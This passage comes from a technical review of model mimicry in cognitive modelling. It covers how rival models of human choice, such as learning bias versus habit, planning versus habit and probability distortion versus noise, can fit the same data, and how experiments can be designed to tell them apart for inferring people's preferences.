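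Sample size had a large effect. On data generated by the sum of exponentials, that model's log-likelihood was higher than the hyperbolic curve's by an average of 3.9 points with 280 trials at each of six delays, and by 94 with 1,728 trials at each. In one comparison, with 40 trials per delay, going from 5 delays to 13 raised the average difference from 0.7 to 8.6. Across all 25 designs, though, the average difference correlated 0.85 with the number of trials and −0.09 with the number of delays. Navarro and colleagues suspect that extra delays do little when each has few trials. The discounting example suggests that the correlation with delays is also weak because the number of delays doesn't reflect how far apart they are.

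A landscape also helps researchers interpret human data, because they can plot the real fits among the simulated ones. Navarro and colleagues did this for 77 published data sets. For 70% to 81% of them, depending on the pair of models, either model could plausibly have produced the fits, so those data sets were weak evidence for one model over the other.

Ten data sets fell outside the landscapes of all four models. Seven were visibly noisy, but the other three came from nearly identical experiments and formed smooth, nearly identical curves. The researchers who collected these three data sets had fitted a looser version of the sum of exponentials and obtained an r² above 0.9, which they considered a very good account of the data. Landscaping indicated that none of the four models could plausibly have generated them. Cross-fitting could miss such a case because it uses only the difference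 between two models' fits, not how poor both fits are.

### More than two models

A single difference in fit can compare only two models. For three or more, Schultheis and Naidu treat each simulated data set as a point, with each model's fit to the data as one coordinate. The data sets generated by each model form a cloud of points, and the researcher then decides which cloud the real data belong to.

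One simple way to choose between the models is to find the ten simulated points nearest the observed one and pick the model that generated most of them. Schultheis and Singhaniya, in *Decision Criteria for Model Comparison Using the Parametric Bootstrap Cross-Fitting Method*, found this rule nearly optimal in many two-model comparisons.

McArthur and Humphries prefer methods that also give each model a probability. In their example, they drew 100 numbers from an exponential distribution and compared that distribution with two similar ones, the log-normal and the chi-squared. All three of their methods correctly chose the exponential, but the method that assumed every cloud has the same shape gave it a probability of 67%, while the two that allowed different shapes gave it more than 99%. Such a probability depends heavily on how the researcher describes the clouds.

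They also take their simulation parameters from fits to resampled data. In Schultheis and Naidu's tests, this data-informed version did worse with three models too.

### One-way mimicry and the value of a good fit

One model can often imitate another much better than the other can imitate it. Navarro and colleagues found a clear case in the design of a 1925 study of memory for advertisements. The sum of exponentials led the hyperbolic curve by an average of 23.5 points when it had generated the data, but the hyperbolic curve led by an average of only 4.5 when the data were its own. This design can therefore provide fairly clear evidence if people's forgetting follows the sum of exponentials. The evidence will usually be much weaker if their forgetting is hyperbolic, because the sum of exponentials can take nearly the same shape.

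Here the more flexible model has more parameters, so AIC and BIC at least penalise it. But Navarro and colleagues also compared two models of speech perception, which predict the syllable people report after seeing a speaker's lips and hearing a sound. One model multiplies the evidence from sight and sound, and the other averages it. In an experiment with two lip movements and eight sounds, each model has ten parameters, so AIC and BIC penalise both equally. Yet the multiplying model fitted better in 30% of the data sets that the averaging model had generated.

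Requiring the multiplying model to win by at least 1.9 points reduced that error rate from 30% to 3.5% and raised the error rate in the other direction only to 0.3%. Adding trials with sight alone or sound alone reduced the 30% error rate to 1% without requiring that margin. Much of the confusion was therefore specific to the stimuli in the first design.

A better fit from the more flexible model may then be little evidence of which model is right. Roberts and Pashler argued more broadly in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000) that a good fit supports a theory only if the theory rules out outcomes that were plausible beforehand and the data are precise enough to show that those outcomes did not occur.

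The snack test illustrates both conditions. The model with separate values for every pair can fit any three choice shares, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it. The softmax rule with fixed values predicts that the person will choose A over C 88% of the time. If the person chooses A in 87 of 100 choices, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and the result supports the rule because it excludes plausible alternatives such as 75%. If the person chooses A in 9 of 10 choices, the fit is almost as close, but the result excludes very little.

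Pitt and Myung stressed in *When a Good Fit Can Be Bad* (2002) that a flexible model also fits the random noise in a sample, so it can fit better than a simpler model that is closer to the process that generated the data.

### Response-time models that can fit anything

Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters for models of response times, which some of the studies described earlier used to get more information from each choice. The most common of these models is the diffusion model, as *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* explains. Evidence drifts noisily until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each response. Its basic parameters are the drift rate, the distance between the thresholds, the starting point, and the time taken by everything other than the decision (the non-decision time). In the full version, the drift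 rate varies from trial to trial with a normal distribution, and the starting point and non-decision time vary with uniform distributions.

A second model, the linear ballistic accumulator, gives each response its own total, which rises in a straight line at a rate that varies between trials. The first total to reach the threshold determines the response.

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved that if the variation between trials can take any form, both models can exactly match any pattern of choices and response times. For example, suppose the threshold is 1 and each total starts at 0, so that the response time in seconds is 1 divided by the rate. Someone picks A after 0.5 seconds on 40% of trials and B after 1 second on the other 60%. The model fits these data perfectly if A's total rises at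 a rate of 2 while B's stands still on 40% of trials, and B's rises at a rate of 1 while A's stands still on the rest. The same method works for any other data. It does for response times what setting each reward to the logarithm of the action's probability does for choices.

An additional assumption can make even this case testable. If asking the person to hurry halves the threshold but leaves the rates unchanged, the response times must fall to 0.25 and 0.5 seconds. Jones and Dzhafarov question on theoretical grounds whether instructions leave the rates unchanged, and their proof drops that assumption. For the diffusion model, the proof also requires the moment-to-moment noise to be arbitrarily small. Jones and Dzhafarov conclude that the models' predictions come from assumptions such as the normal distribution of rates, which modellers usually regard as technical details.

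Two replies defend the usual restrictions. *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) calls the main result unsurprising, since any model with arbitrarily flexible distributions can fit everything. It points out that nobody had proposed such a model in more than half a century of work on decision-making. It also rejects the conclusion that existing models owe their success to their distributional assumptions. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014), in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, object that a model whose evidence grows without noise is not the diffusion model. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) respond to both replies in *Analyzability, Ad Hoc Restrictions, and Excessive Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models*.

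The replies seem right about the models that researchers fit. With normally distributed rates and a fixed amount of noise, many possible patterns of data would contradict the diffusion model. But this does not show which of the model's assumptions the data support. If another reasonable distribution would reverse a conclusion, that conclusion depends on the assumption of normality.

Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, found a case of mimicry with most of the restrictions restored. Accumulation rates could not change with instructions to hurry, their distribution had to have a single peak, and the diffusion model had to keep some of its noise. Jones examined whether the starting point varies between trials, an assumption researchers had considered essential for fitting data.

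On a single trial without noise, a total that starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.8 per second reaches a threshold of 1 after one second, as does one that starts at 0 and rises by 1 per second. Variation in starting points can therefore look like variation in rates. Jones proved that the standard linear ballistic accumulator is exactly equivalent to a version with a fixed starting point and a different single-peaked distribution of rates. In simulations based on real data, a diffusion model with a fixed starting point and the same amount of noise also closely imitated the standard diffusion model. A good fit by either standard model is thus weak evidence that starting points vary.

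Boltzmann rationality has a similar technical detail, which is that all choices share a single β. Suppose the researcher knows the value of every option and each choice is between two options. If β can differ freely between pairs, the softmax rule can match any choice shares in which the better option is chosen more than half the time. The rule predicts how quickly errors become rarer as the difference in value grows only if all pairs share one β.

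## Cases in which rival explanations of human choice predicted the same data

Model mimicry has led to disputes in research on learning, planning, memory and risk. Each dispute affects what researchers can conclude about people's beliefs or desires.

### Good news or habit

The slot-machine learner described earlier has one learning rate for all outcomes. Many researchers have fitted two, α₊ for outcomes better than expected and α₋ for outcomes worse than expected. They often found that α₊ was larger, as if people took more notice of good news. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) also looked at learning from what the rejected option would have paid, and found that people learned more from bad news about that option. Both results fit a single tendency to learn more from outcomes that confirm a choice.

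Someone who tends to repeat choices can look like someone who learns more from wins than from losses. Suppose a biased learner, with learning rates of α₊ = 0.5 for wins and α₋ = 0.2 for losses, tries a machine twice, wins and then loses. The machine's value rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.4. If β is 3 and the other machine is still at 0, the player picks the same machine a third time with probability 0.77. A player who learns equally from wins and losses, with α = 0.5, ends up with a value of 0.25 and a probability of 0.68. But if this player also has a choice kernel, with α꜀ = 0.3 and β꜀ = 0.88, the probability is 0.77 again. The two players differ after a loss on the first play, when the habitual player repeats the choice with probability 0.57 and the biased learner with 0.50. Detecting differences of that size takes many choices.

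Katahira described in 2018 how a tendency to repeat choices can be confused with a tendency to learn more from better-than-expected outcomes. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) then fitted a model of each tendency to data simulated from the other. Fitting the model with two learning rates produced a false learning bias in simulated people who only repeated their choices, and fitting the model with a choice kernel produced false repetition in those who only learned asymmetrically. A combined model appeared to measure both tendencies correctly.

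They then had 143 people play online. When players saw only the outcome of their own choice, fitting the model with two learning rates showed a bias towards good news (p < 0.00001). Allowing for a tendency to repeat the last choice weakened the bias (p = 0.03), and a full choice kernel, which also covers earlier choices, removed it (p = 0.59). The 2017 study had considered repetition as a rival explanation, but only repetition of the most recent choice. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed its data with the full kernel, the bias vanished in the 20 people who saw only their own outcomes. It shrank but remained significant (p = 0.03) in the 20 who saw the outcomes of both options.

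Some asymmetries remain under the combined model. In an older data set from Niv and colleagues, 16 people had learned more from bad news than from good. That difference was still present under the combined model, and the estimated tendency to repeat choices was almost zero.

Palminteri (2023), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, replied with a larger reanalysis of nine experiments and 363 people. Adding the choice kernel significantly reduced the bias, but the bias remained significant in most experiments and across all nine combined.

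Both sides assumed that the combined model gives unbiased estimates. In a 2025 preprint, *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran tested this on ten experiments from four published papers. They fitted each participant's data with a model that repeats choices but learns equally from good and bad news, simulated 1,001 data sets from each fit, and fitted the combined model to those. The combined model's estimates showed a learning bias in nearly every experiment, although none of the simulated people had one.

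The false bias arose partly because the earlier studies used a prior that assumed the weight on past choices was probably close to zero. This lowered the estimates of that weight, so the fitted learning rates accounted for the rest of the repetition. Fitting without the prior reduced the false bias but did not remove it. In simulations of one common design, the bias disappeared only with about 7,000 trials per person, whereas these experiments usually had 200 to 400. The recovery correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 that Sugawara and Katahira had reported could not reveal this bias.

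Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the bias in real participants with the false bias in the simulated ones, rather than with zero. The bias was significant in five of the ten experiments when measured as α₊ − α₋, compared with six under the earlier method, and in four when measured relative to the sum of the two learning rates, compared with eight. Across all ten experiments together, it was still highly significant on both measures (p < 0.001), and they reached the same conclusion in a later version of the preprint. People probably do learn somewhat more from outcomes that confirm their choices, but several of the experiments that seemed to show this are not good evidence for it on their own.

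Controlling for repetition rules out only one rival explanation. *Learning From Success or Failure?* found a bias towards good news in a gambling task even with this control, but the bias disappeared when the model let learning rates change during the task. The data could not show which model was right, since constant learning rates better explained the choices of 55 participants and changing rates better explained those of 54.

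Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task that would show the difference without model fitting. It has two good options that pay 2 on average and two poor ones that pay 1 on average. Within each pair, one option's payouts vary more than the other's. People first choose between good and poor options and see what both would have paid. Later they choose between the two good options, and between the two poor ones, without feedback.

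Someone who learns more from confirming outcomes will overrate the more variable of two good options, because its unusually high payouts get extra weight. They will underrate the more variable of two poor options, which they mostly rejected, because its unusually low payouts get extra weight. Simulated people who only repeated choices had no preference within either pair. A person who simply likes risk would prefer the more variable option in both pairs.

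Simulated evolution provides a weak reason to expect the learning bias. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, had populations of 1,000 simulated players compete for 200 generations. When the two options gave a reward 25% and 75% of the time, a bias towards good news evolved in every run, whatever the starting population. A tendency to repeat choices evolved in all runs from some starting populations and in none from another. But a bias towards bad news evolved in 64% of runs when the options gave a reward 45% and 95% of the time. The simulations test which bias would be useful, so we cannot use them to identify which one produced a given set of human choices.

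If repetition is the true explanation, researchers have been wrong about what players believe. With learning rates of α₊ = 0.5 for wins and α₋ = 0.2 for losses, the learned value of a machine that pays half the time averages 0.71, so the player seems to overestimate it badly. A player who learns equally from wins and losses but tends to repeat choices has an average estimate of 0.5, which is correct. Researchers using an IRL method that allows for neither process would make a different mistake and conclude that the player likes that machine for its own sake.

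### Planning or habit

Researchers designed the two-step task described earlier to separate planning from habit. Only the second choice can earn a reward. In a typical version, choosing left at the first stage leads to a pink state 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and choosing right reverses these odds.

Suppose someone chooses left, lands in blue by the rare route and wins. Habit would make them more likely to choose left again, because a reward followed that choice. Planning would make them more likely to choose right, the usual way to blue. *Active inference and the two-step task* sets out these predictions. Researchers call habit "model-free" and planning "model-based", where the model is the person's own map of the task. People's choices usually show some of each pattern, and researchers have generally concluded that people combine the two strategies.

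In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulation that model-free strategies can produce choices that look like planning, in some cases because of apparently harmless changes to the task. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) also examined how such changes affect the choices expected from each strategy.

A small calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose pink pays 80% of the time and blue 20%, and these rates never change. A person has stopped learning and now chooses at random, with an 80% chance of choosing left on each trial. The last column gives the probability that this person repeats the first choice from the previous trial.

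| Previous trial | Habit predicts | Planning predicts | Fixed 80% preference for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual state, reward | More repetition | More repetition | 76% |
| Usual state, no reward | Less repetition | Less repetition | 50% |
| Rare state, reward | More repetition | Less repetition | 50% |
| Rare state, no reward | Less repetition | More repetition | 76% |

The last column matches the planning pattern exactly, although this person does not plan or even react to rewards. A reward in the usual state mostly means that the person chose left and reached pink, and no reward in the rare state mostly means that they chose left and reached blue. In both cases they will probably choose left again, because they choose left on most trials. The pattern disappears if we look only at trials on which the person chose left, where the repetition rate is 80% in every row. The problem is smaller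 in the original task, where the chances of reward drift independently, so neither state stays better for long.

Akam and colleagues also describe habits that would pass such a check. A person could treat the last outcome as a cue and learn by trial and error that left tends to be rewarded after a win in pink, and right after a win in blue. By following these two rules, the person would respond to the previous trial as a planner does, without thinking about where either choice leads. Learning such rules takes many trials, so this is a greater concern in studies of animals that train on the task for weeks than in studies of people who do 200 trials.

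The standard analysis can also mistake planning for habit. Left leads to pink 70% of the time and to blue 30%, so a planner's preference for left depends on 0.4 times the difference in value between pink and blue. Suppose a planner regards rare transitions as flukes and learns less after them. Compared with a loss, a win then raises the value of the state reached by 0.5 after a usual transition but by only 0.2 after a rare one. The preference for repeating the first choice changes by +0.20 after a usual transition and by −0.08 after a rare one. On average a win makes repetition more likely, which the standard analysis attributes to habit.

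In a 2020 paper, Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners who misunderstood the task and found that the planners' choices could look like a mixture of planning and habit. They also reported that many participants did misunderstand the task. When they gave people more detailed instructions, the choices showed little or no simple habit. This makes it doubtful that earlier results measured habit at all, though people may also rely on habit more when they find a task confusing.

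*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines another rival explanation, in which people plan but choose whole sequences of actions. Someone who wins after "left, then top" may repeat the entire sequence, even if the win came by the rare route, and so appear to have a habit of choosing left. In two experiments designed to distinguish the explanations, the researchers found evidence of both simple habit and planned sequences.

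It is also unclear what the fitted balance between habit and planning measures in an individual. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people with greater working memory capacity had scores closer to planning, with a correlation of magnitude 0.41. The researchers had wanted a measure of habit to show correlations below 0.30. Planning may require memory, but people with better memory may also understand the instructions better.

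A researcher who mistakes habit for planning will credit the person with beliefs about where each choice leads, while one who mistakes a confused planner for someone acting from habit will ignore choices that reflect what the person wants. Even a researcher who correctly assumes planning can misjudge the person's values by assuming that their beliefs are correct. If left leads to pink 70% of the time but the person thinks it does so 90% of the time, their preference for left depends on 0.8 times the difference in value between pink and blue, not 0.4 times. An IRL method that uses the true 70% will estimate that difference to be twice as large as it is.

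### Reward learning, or memory and habit

In both disputes so far, researchers assumed that people gradually learn each option's value from its rewards. Collins (2025) questions this assumption for seven data sets with 594 people in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*.

In the task, people see between two and six pictures and have to learn which of three keys goes with each, using feedback on whether they were right. With two pictures, they can remember the answers and make almost no mistakes, but with six they cannot, and they improve slowly. Researchers had explained this as a mixture of a fast working memory, which holds only a few items and forgets them quickly, and a slow process that learns values from rewards.

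Collins replaced the slow process with one that ignores rewards. Each time a person presses a key for a picture, the link between that picture and that key gets stronger, whether the answer was right or wrong. On its own, this process performed at chance in simulations of a two-option task. When memory also influenced the choices, the simulated person chose good options often enough for habit to reinforce them, and the resulting behaviour resembled that of a reward learner.

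Ordinary two-option tasks can hardly separate these explanations, because there is only one wrong answer and avoiding it is the same as choosing the right one. With three keys, each picture has two wrong answers. Suppose someone has pressed wrong key A three times and wrong key B once. With a learning rate of 0.1 and starting values of 1/3, a reward learner's values are now 0.24 for A and 0.30 for B, so the next error should more often be B. Under the habit process, the strengths are 0.51 for A and 0.40 for B, so the next error should more often be A.

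Collins therefore counted, for each error, how often the person had already made it and how often they had made the other one. When there were few pictures, people tended to avoid errors they had made before. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that included that condition. In two data sets, people late in learning were instead more likely to repeat the error they had made more often. The models with reward learning could not reproduce these results. Even when bad outcomes had no effect on their slow process, they predicted that people would go on avoiding old errors, because memory still has some influence with six pictures.

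The model with memory and habit reproduced the errors and had the best average AIC in all six data sets with fully reliable feedback. A similar model also did best in the seventh, where the correct key earned positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. Collins used confusion matrices to confirm that AIC could distinguish the main models, and found that BIC penalised complexity too heavily.

This is strong evidence against the mixture of memory and reward learning that researchers had been using, but weaker evidence that people do not learn values at all. A model that combined memory, habit and reward learning fitted worse than one with only memory and habit, but it could also reproduce the errors, so Collins does not rule it out. Reward learning may also contribute more in other tasks.

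*Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (Bera, Fengler and colleagues, 2026) used response times to separate memory from slow reward learning in the same kind of task. The two processes often favour the same key, so it is hard to tell from choices alone which one was responsible. But responses should speed up abruptly when people remember the answer and gradually when they learn it from rewards. The main analysis compared 87 healthy people with 67 people with schizophrenia.

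The model fitted only to choices gave higher learning rates than the model fitted to both choices and response times. To see which estimates were better, Bera and colleagues used a later test that neither model had been fitted to. People saw pairs of pictures from different parts of the experiment and picked the one that had earned more rewards. By then they had seen too many other pictures for working memory to help. For the healthy group, the model fitted only to choices overpredicted accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while the model fitted to both underpredicted it by 1.9 points.

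When the researchers set the slow process's learning rate to zero, the joint model no longer matched people's accuracy or response times. This shows that the model needs a slow process, but not whether habit could serve as that process. The later test does not clearly exclude habit either. People press the same key most consistently for pictures they have learned well, which are also the pictures that earned them the most rewards. They might therefore answer correctly by picking the picture with the strongest habit. A direct comparison would fit both versions of the slow process to the same choices and response times, then use each to predict the later test.

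In both studies, bad outcomes do little to correct the slow process. In the fits by Bera and colleagues, it learned far less from errors than from correct answers.

An automated search for models has also cast doubt on gradual reward learning in a different task. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, an AI system wrote programs to predict how people choose among four options that pay between 1 and 100 points. The best programs seemed to update the chosen option's value gradually. The researchers then simplified these programs and found that they could replace the old value with the latest payout, as if the person remembered only the last result. The values of the other options did change gradually, drifting towards the average of recent rewards.

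If the habit explanation is right, a frequent choice may be weak evidence of what a person expects or wants. The person who pressed wrong key A three times has had three chances to learn that it is wrong. If they press A again, an IRL method would still infer that they expect a larger reward from A than from B, or like A more.

The choice of model also affects conclusions about patients. Earlier fits to choices alone showed poorer working memory but normal reward learning in people with schizophrenia. The joint model also gave them a lower learning rate, 0.0045 compared with 0.0073 in healthy people. If the slow process is habit, the lower rate would reflect slower habit formation rather than a difference in how patients respond to rewards.

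### Distorted probabilities, noise or confusion

According to prospect theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The usual evidence is that they value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than $22.50.

Careless answers can produce the same averages. Suppose people value lotteries correctly 70% of the time and otherwise name a random amount between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. Their average valuation of a 10% chance of $25 is 0.7 × $2.50 + 0.3 × $12.50 = $5.50. For a 90% chance, it is $19.50. They seem to treat 10% as 22% and 90% as 78%, but they don't distort probabilities. Most random answers are too high for a lottery worth $2.50 because most of the range is above that amount. The median answers would still be $2.50 and $22.50.

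Bhatia and Loomes argued in 2017 that noise can also mislead researchers who study choices between lotteries. A person who weights probabilities correctly can appear to distort them if their preferences vary from moment to moment and they also make errors in responding.

Attention is another possible explanation. In a 2022 paper, Zilker and Pachur simulated people whose choices depend partly on which option they look at, and fitted prospect theory to those choices. The differences in attention showed up as differences in probability weighting. Suppose someone looks at a safe amount 60% of the time and at a 50% chance of $20 the other 40%, and gives half weight to whichever option they are not looking at. They would be indifferent between the lottery and $8.75 for certain, so they would seem to treat 50% as 44%. Zilker and Pachur also found links between attention and probability weighting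 in published data. But people may look longer at an option because they already prefer it, so these links do not show whether the attention or the preference came first.

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked participants to value ordinary lotteries and also "mirrors", which paid the lottery's average for certain. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25, or $2.50. People misvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, and those who made larger errors on mirrors also showed stronger distortions on lotteries. Since a mirror has no probabilities to distort, Oprea concluded that much of the evidence for prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth.

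In a comment on that paper, Banki and colleagues (2025) argued that many participants had not understood the task. They reported that 75% made mistakes on questions about the instructions, and that these participants chose clearly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. The similarity between lotteries and mirrors came mainly from this group. According to a revised version of the comment, participants who probably did understand the task valued mirrors correctly and still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

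Oprea responded that some of the criticisms addressed claims the original paper had not made. In a further reply, Oprea argued that leaving out the people who made mistakes changes the results much less than the medians suggest. Errors on mirrors still tended to go in the direction that prospect theory predicts for lotteries.

That tendency alone is weak evidence. In the example with careless answers, 90% of the random amounts for a $2.50 mirror are too high, so even people who answer at random err mainly in the predicted direction. They would do so on both lotteries and mirrors, which would produce the correlation between the two. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, adds that Oprea's paper does not explain why complexity should lead to the same pattern as prospect theory.

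The people who passed the comprehension questions are better evidence, because the pattern appeared in their lottery valuations but not in their mirror valuations. A general failure to understand the task is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern in this group. But they are only a quarter of the sample and are probably better than average at the arithmetic that mirrors require, so their results cannot show how much of everyone else's behaviour comes from difficulty and how much from a real attitude to risk.

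The answer matters to anyone who wants to act on people's behalf. If a person really values a 10% chance of $25 at $5.50, an adviser should buy it for them when it costs $5. If the $5.50 figure comes from careless answers or confusion, the adviser would be buying a gamble the person never wanted, at an average loss to them of $2.50.

An IRL method that assumes people weight probabilities correctly has to explain the same answers by how much people value money. Value must grow as the amount to the power 1.5 to account for the $5.50 answer for the 10% chance, but to the power 0.42 to account for the $19.50 answer for the 90% chance. The first power implies a strong taste for large prizes, while the second implies that each extra dollar adds less value than the one before.

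## Designing choices on which the models disagree

In several of these disputes, researchers made progress by finding choices on which the rival explanations predict different behaviour. Collins, for example, could separate habit from reward learning because the task had two wrong keys for each picture. Researchers can search for such choices computationally before collecting any data.

### Evidence per choice

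Suppose the true model gives one of two options a probability of p and its rival gives it q. When the person picks that option, the true model's lead in log-likelihood changes by ln(p/q). When they pick the other one, it changes by ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The expected gain per choice is therefore

D = p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the predictions are equal and positive otherwise. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a lead of ln 20, or about 3 points, so an experiment needs about 3/D choices on average to reach them.

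| True model predicts | Rival predicts | D | Choices for expected odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.007 | 430 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.033 | 90 |

A gap of 5 percentage points distinguishes the models better when both predict the same choice with near certainty, because errors are then six times as likely under one model as under the other. But a single error in the last row favours the rival as much as 35 correct choices favour the true model, so one lapse of attention can cancel most of the evidence from a session.

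These numbers are averages. With predictions of 0.80 and 0.50, the wrong model still leads after 16 choices in about 8% of experiments. Reaching 20 to 1 in 95% of experiments takes about 50 choices where the average is 16, and about 1,460 where the average is 430. Simulating the whole spread of results is safer, as Schreiber, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) did for a slot-machine task in *Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis*. They found that in some circumstances the task probably could not show that two groups differ in how much they explore at random, even with large samples and a large true difference.

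The researcher also has to refit the rival, as in the discounting example, so the useful figure is the evidence that remains when the rival's parameters take their most favourable values:

E = min Σᵢ nᵢ · D(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of times item i appears, and the minimum is over the rival's parameters.

### An example with planning depth

Suppose a person can take 4 points now or wait and get 10 at the next step. An occasional planner looks ahead on a random half of the trials. On the other half she considers only immediate rewards, so she values waiting at 0. A discounter always looks ahead but multiplies the later reward by γ. Both choose by the softmax rule with β = 0.5.

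When the occasional planner looks ahead, waiting is worth 6 more than taking the 4, and she waits with probability 0.95. When she doesn't look ahead, waiting seems to be worth 4 less than taking the 4, and she waits with probability 0.12. On average, she waits with probability 0.54. The discounter also waits with probability 0.54 if γ is 0.43, because he then values the later reward at 4.3.

| Choice | Occasional planner | Discounter (β = 0.5, γ = 0.43) | Discounting model refitted to the planner (β = 0.02, γ = 1) |
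|---|---|---|---|
| 4 now or 10 next step: waits | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 now or 20 next step: waits | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 4 or 0, both now: takes the 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

Raising the later reward to 20 seems to solve the problem. It hardly changes how often the occasional planner waits, because she already waited almost every time she looked ahead, and she doesn't see the later reward when she doesn't look ahead. The discounter now waits with probability 0.91. By the formula for D, about 7 answers to this item should give odds of 20 to 1.

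That calculation kept β at 0.5 and γ at 0.43. If the researcher refits the discounting model to the occasional planner's choices, β = 0.02 and γ = 1 reproduce both of her waiting rates to within 2 percentage points. These values imply that she values later rewards in full but chooses almost at random. The researcher would need about 6,800 choices, split evenly between the two items, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against this version of the model, and more than 18,000 to reach them against the exact best fit, which has β = 0.016.

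The third item, a choice between 4 and 0 with both available now, rules out this explanation. Neither planning nor discounting affects this choice, so it measures only β. The occasional planner takes the 4 with probability 0.88, but the refitted model predicts 0.52. If all three items appear equally often, the best-fitting discounting model has β = 0.36 and γ = 0.28. It predicts probabilities of 0.39, 0.63 and 0.81. These differ enough from the planner's that about 120 choices in total give expected odds of 20 to 1.

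The third item does not distinguish the occasional planner from the original discounter, because both take the 4 equally often. A researcher who picked items only by how much the original predictions differ would have left it out. A test of a softmax model should therefore include some control items whose answers depend on the noise but not on the disputed process.

Control items also rest on an assumption, here that people are equally noisy about immediate and later rewards. A rival model with a separate β for choices that involve later rewards could still reproduce the choices on all three items. To test that rival, the researcher can offer a choice between 4 and 10, both delivered at the next step. The occasional planner picks at random when she does not look ahead, because both options then look worthless, and overall she takes the 10 with probability 0.73. A discounter with β = 0.02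 and γ = 1 takes it with probability 0.53. Even after refitting, about 160 choices, divided among this item and the two that offer 4 now, give expected odds of 20 to 1.

The distinction affects what an adviser should do. If the person values 10 points later as much as 4.3 points now, she is right to prefer 5 points now. If she values the later points in full but often overlooks them, a reminder would help her. An IRL method that lets planning depth vary can represent both people, but it can distinguish them only if the data include choices they would make differently.

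### Adaptive designs

Adaptive design optimisation automates this search and repeats it during the experiment. It rates a design d by how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which model is right:

U(d) = Σₘ p(m) Σₓ p(x | m, d) · ln [p(m | x, d) / p(m)]

Here p(m) is the current probability of model m, x is a possible result, and p(m | x, d) is the model's probability after that result. To calculate p(x | m, d), the computer averages the model's predictions over all the parameter values that are still plausible, rather than using a single set of values. It then runs the design with the highest U, updates the probabilities of the models and their parameters by Bayes' rule, and searches for the next design.

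Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, were the first to use the method on people to compare curves of forgetting. The candidates were power, exponential and hyperbolic curves. Participants saw six words, read other words aloud during a delay, and then tried to recall the six. The algorithm chose three delays between 1 and 40 seconds for each participant, who did nine trials at each delay. The researchers ran four experiments, each with five participants tested one after another.

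The algorithm began with delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds, over which the power curve falls much more steeply than the others. In one experiment, it switched to 1, 11 and 36 seconds after the first participant's results. The power curve ended with probabilities of 0.89 and over 0.99 in two experiments. In the other two it had the lowest probability of any curve, at 0.09 and 0.15, but the evidence was too weak to exclude any of them.

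The algorithm updated a single set of parameters across five people, which is a weakness because differences between people could be mistaken for evidence about the shape of the curve. When the second participant in one experiment remembered fewer words than the second participant in another, especially at the longest delay, the leading model changed from the power curve to the hyperbolic one. Testing one person throughout would avoid this problem, but practice and fatigue could then affect how much that person remembered.

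Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues (2016), in *On the Functional Form of Temporal Discounting*, later applied the method to six models of discounting. No single model could describe the full range of behaviour across participants. IRL methods that give everyone the same discount function may therefore misdescribe some people, even if each person has their own discount rate.

The search can be slow because the computer must fit every model to many simulated data sets for each candidate design. One remedy is to train a neural network to approximate the fitting. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) extends this approach to a family of models, so that researchers do not have to train a new network every time they change an assumption.

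### When the best design is unusual

Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024), in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, searched for the payout probabilities that would best separate three models of how people explore in a task with three slot machines. The best probabilities they found were 0, 0 and 0.6 for one block of 30 plays and 1, 1 and 0 for another. These values are more extreme than experimenters usually choose. When two machines always pay, a player has no financial reason to prefer one over the other, so switching between them shows a taste for variety and staying with one shows a tendency to repeat choices.

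They randomly assigned 326 people to this design or to a set of ordinary ones, whose payout probabilities they drew at random. The optimised design usually left less uncertainty about which model fitted a person best. It also changed the answer:

| Best-fitting model | Optimised design | Ordinary designs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats wins, otherwise favours promising machines | 37% | 36% |
| Usually picks the best machine, with a tendency to repeat or switch | 45% | 14% |
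| Moves between hidden states of exploring and exploiting | 18% | 51% |

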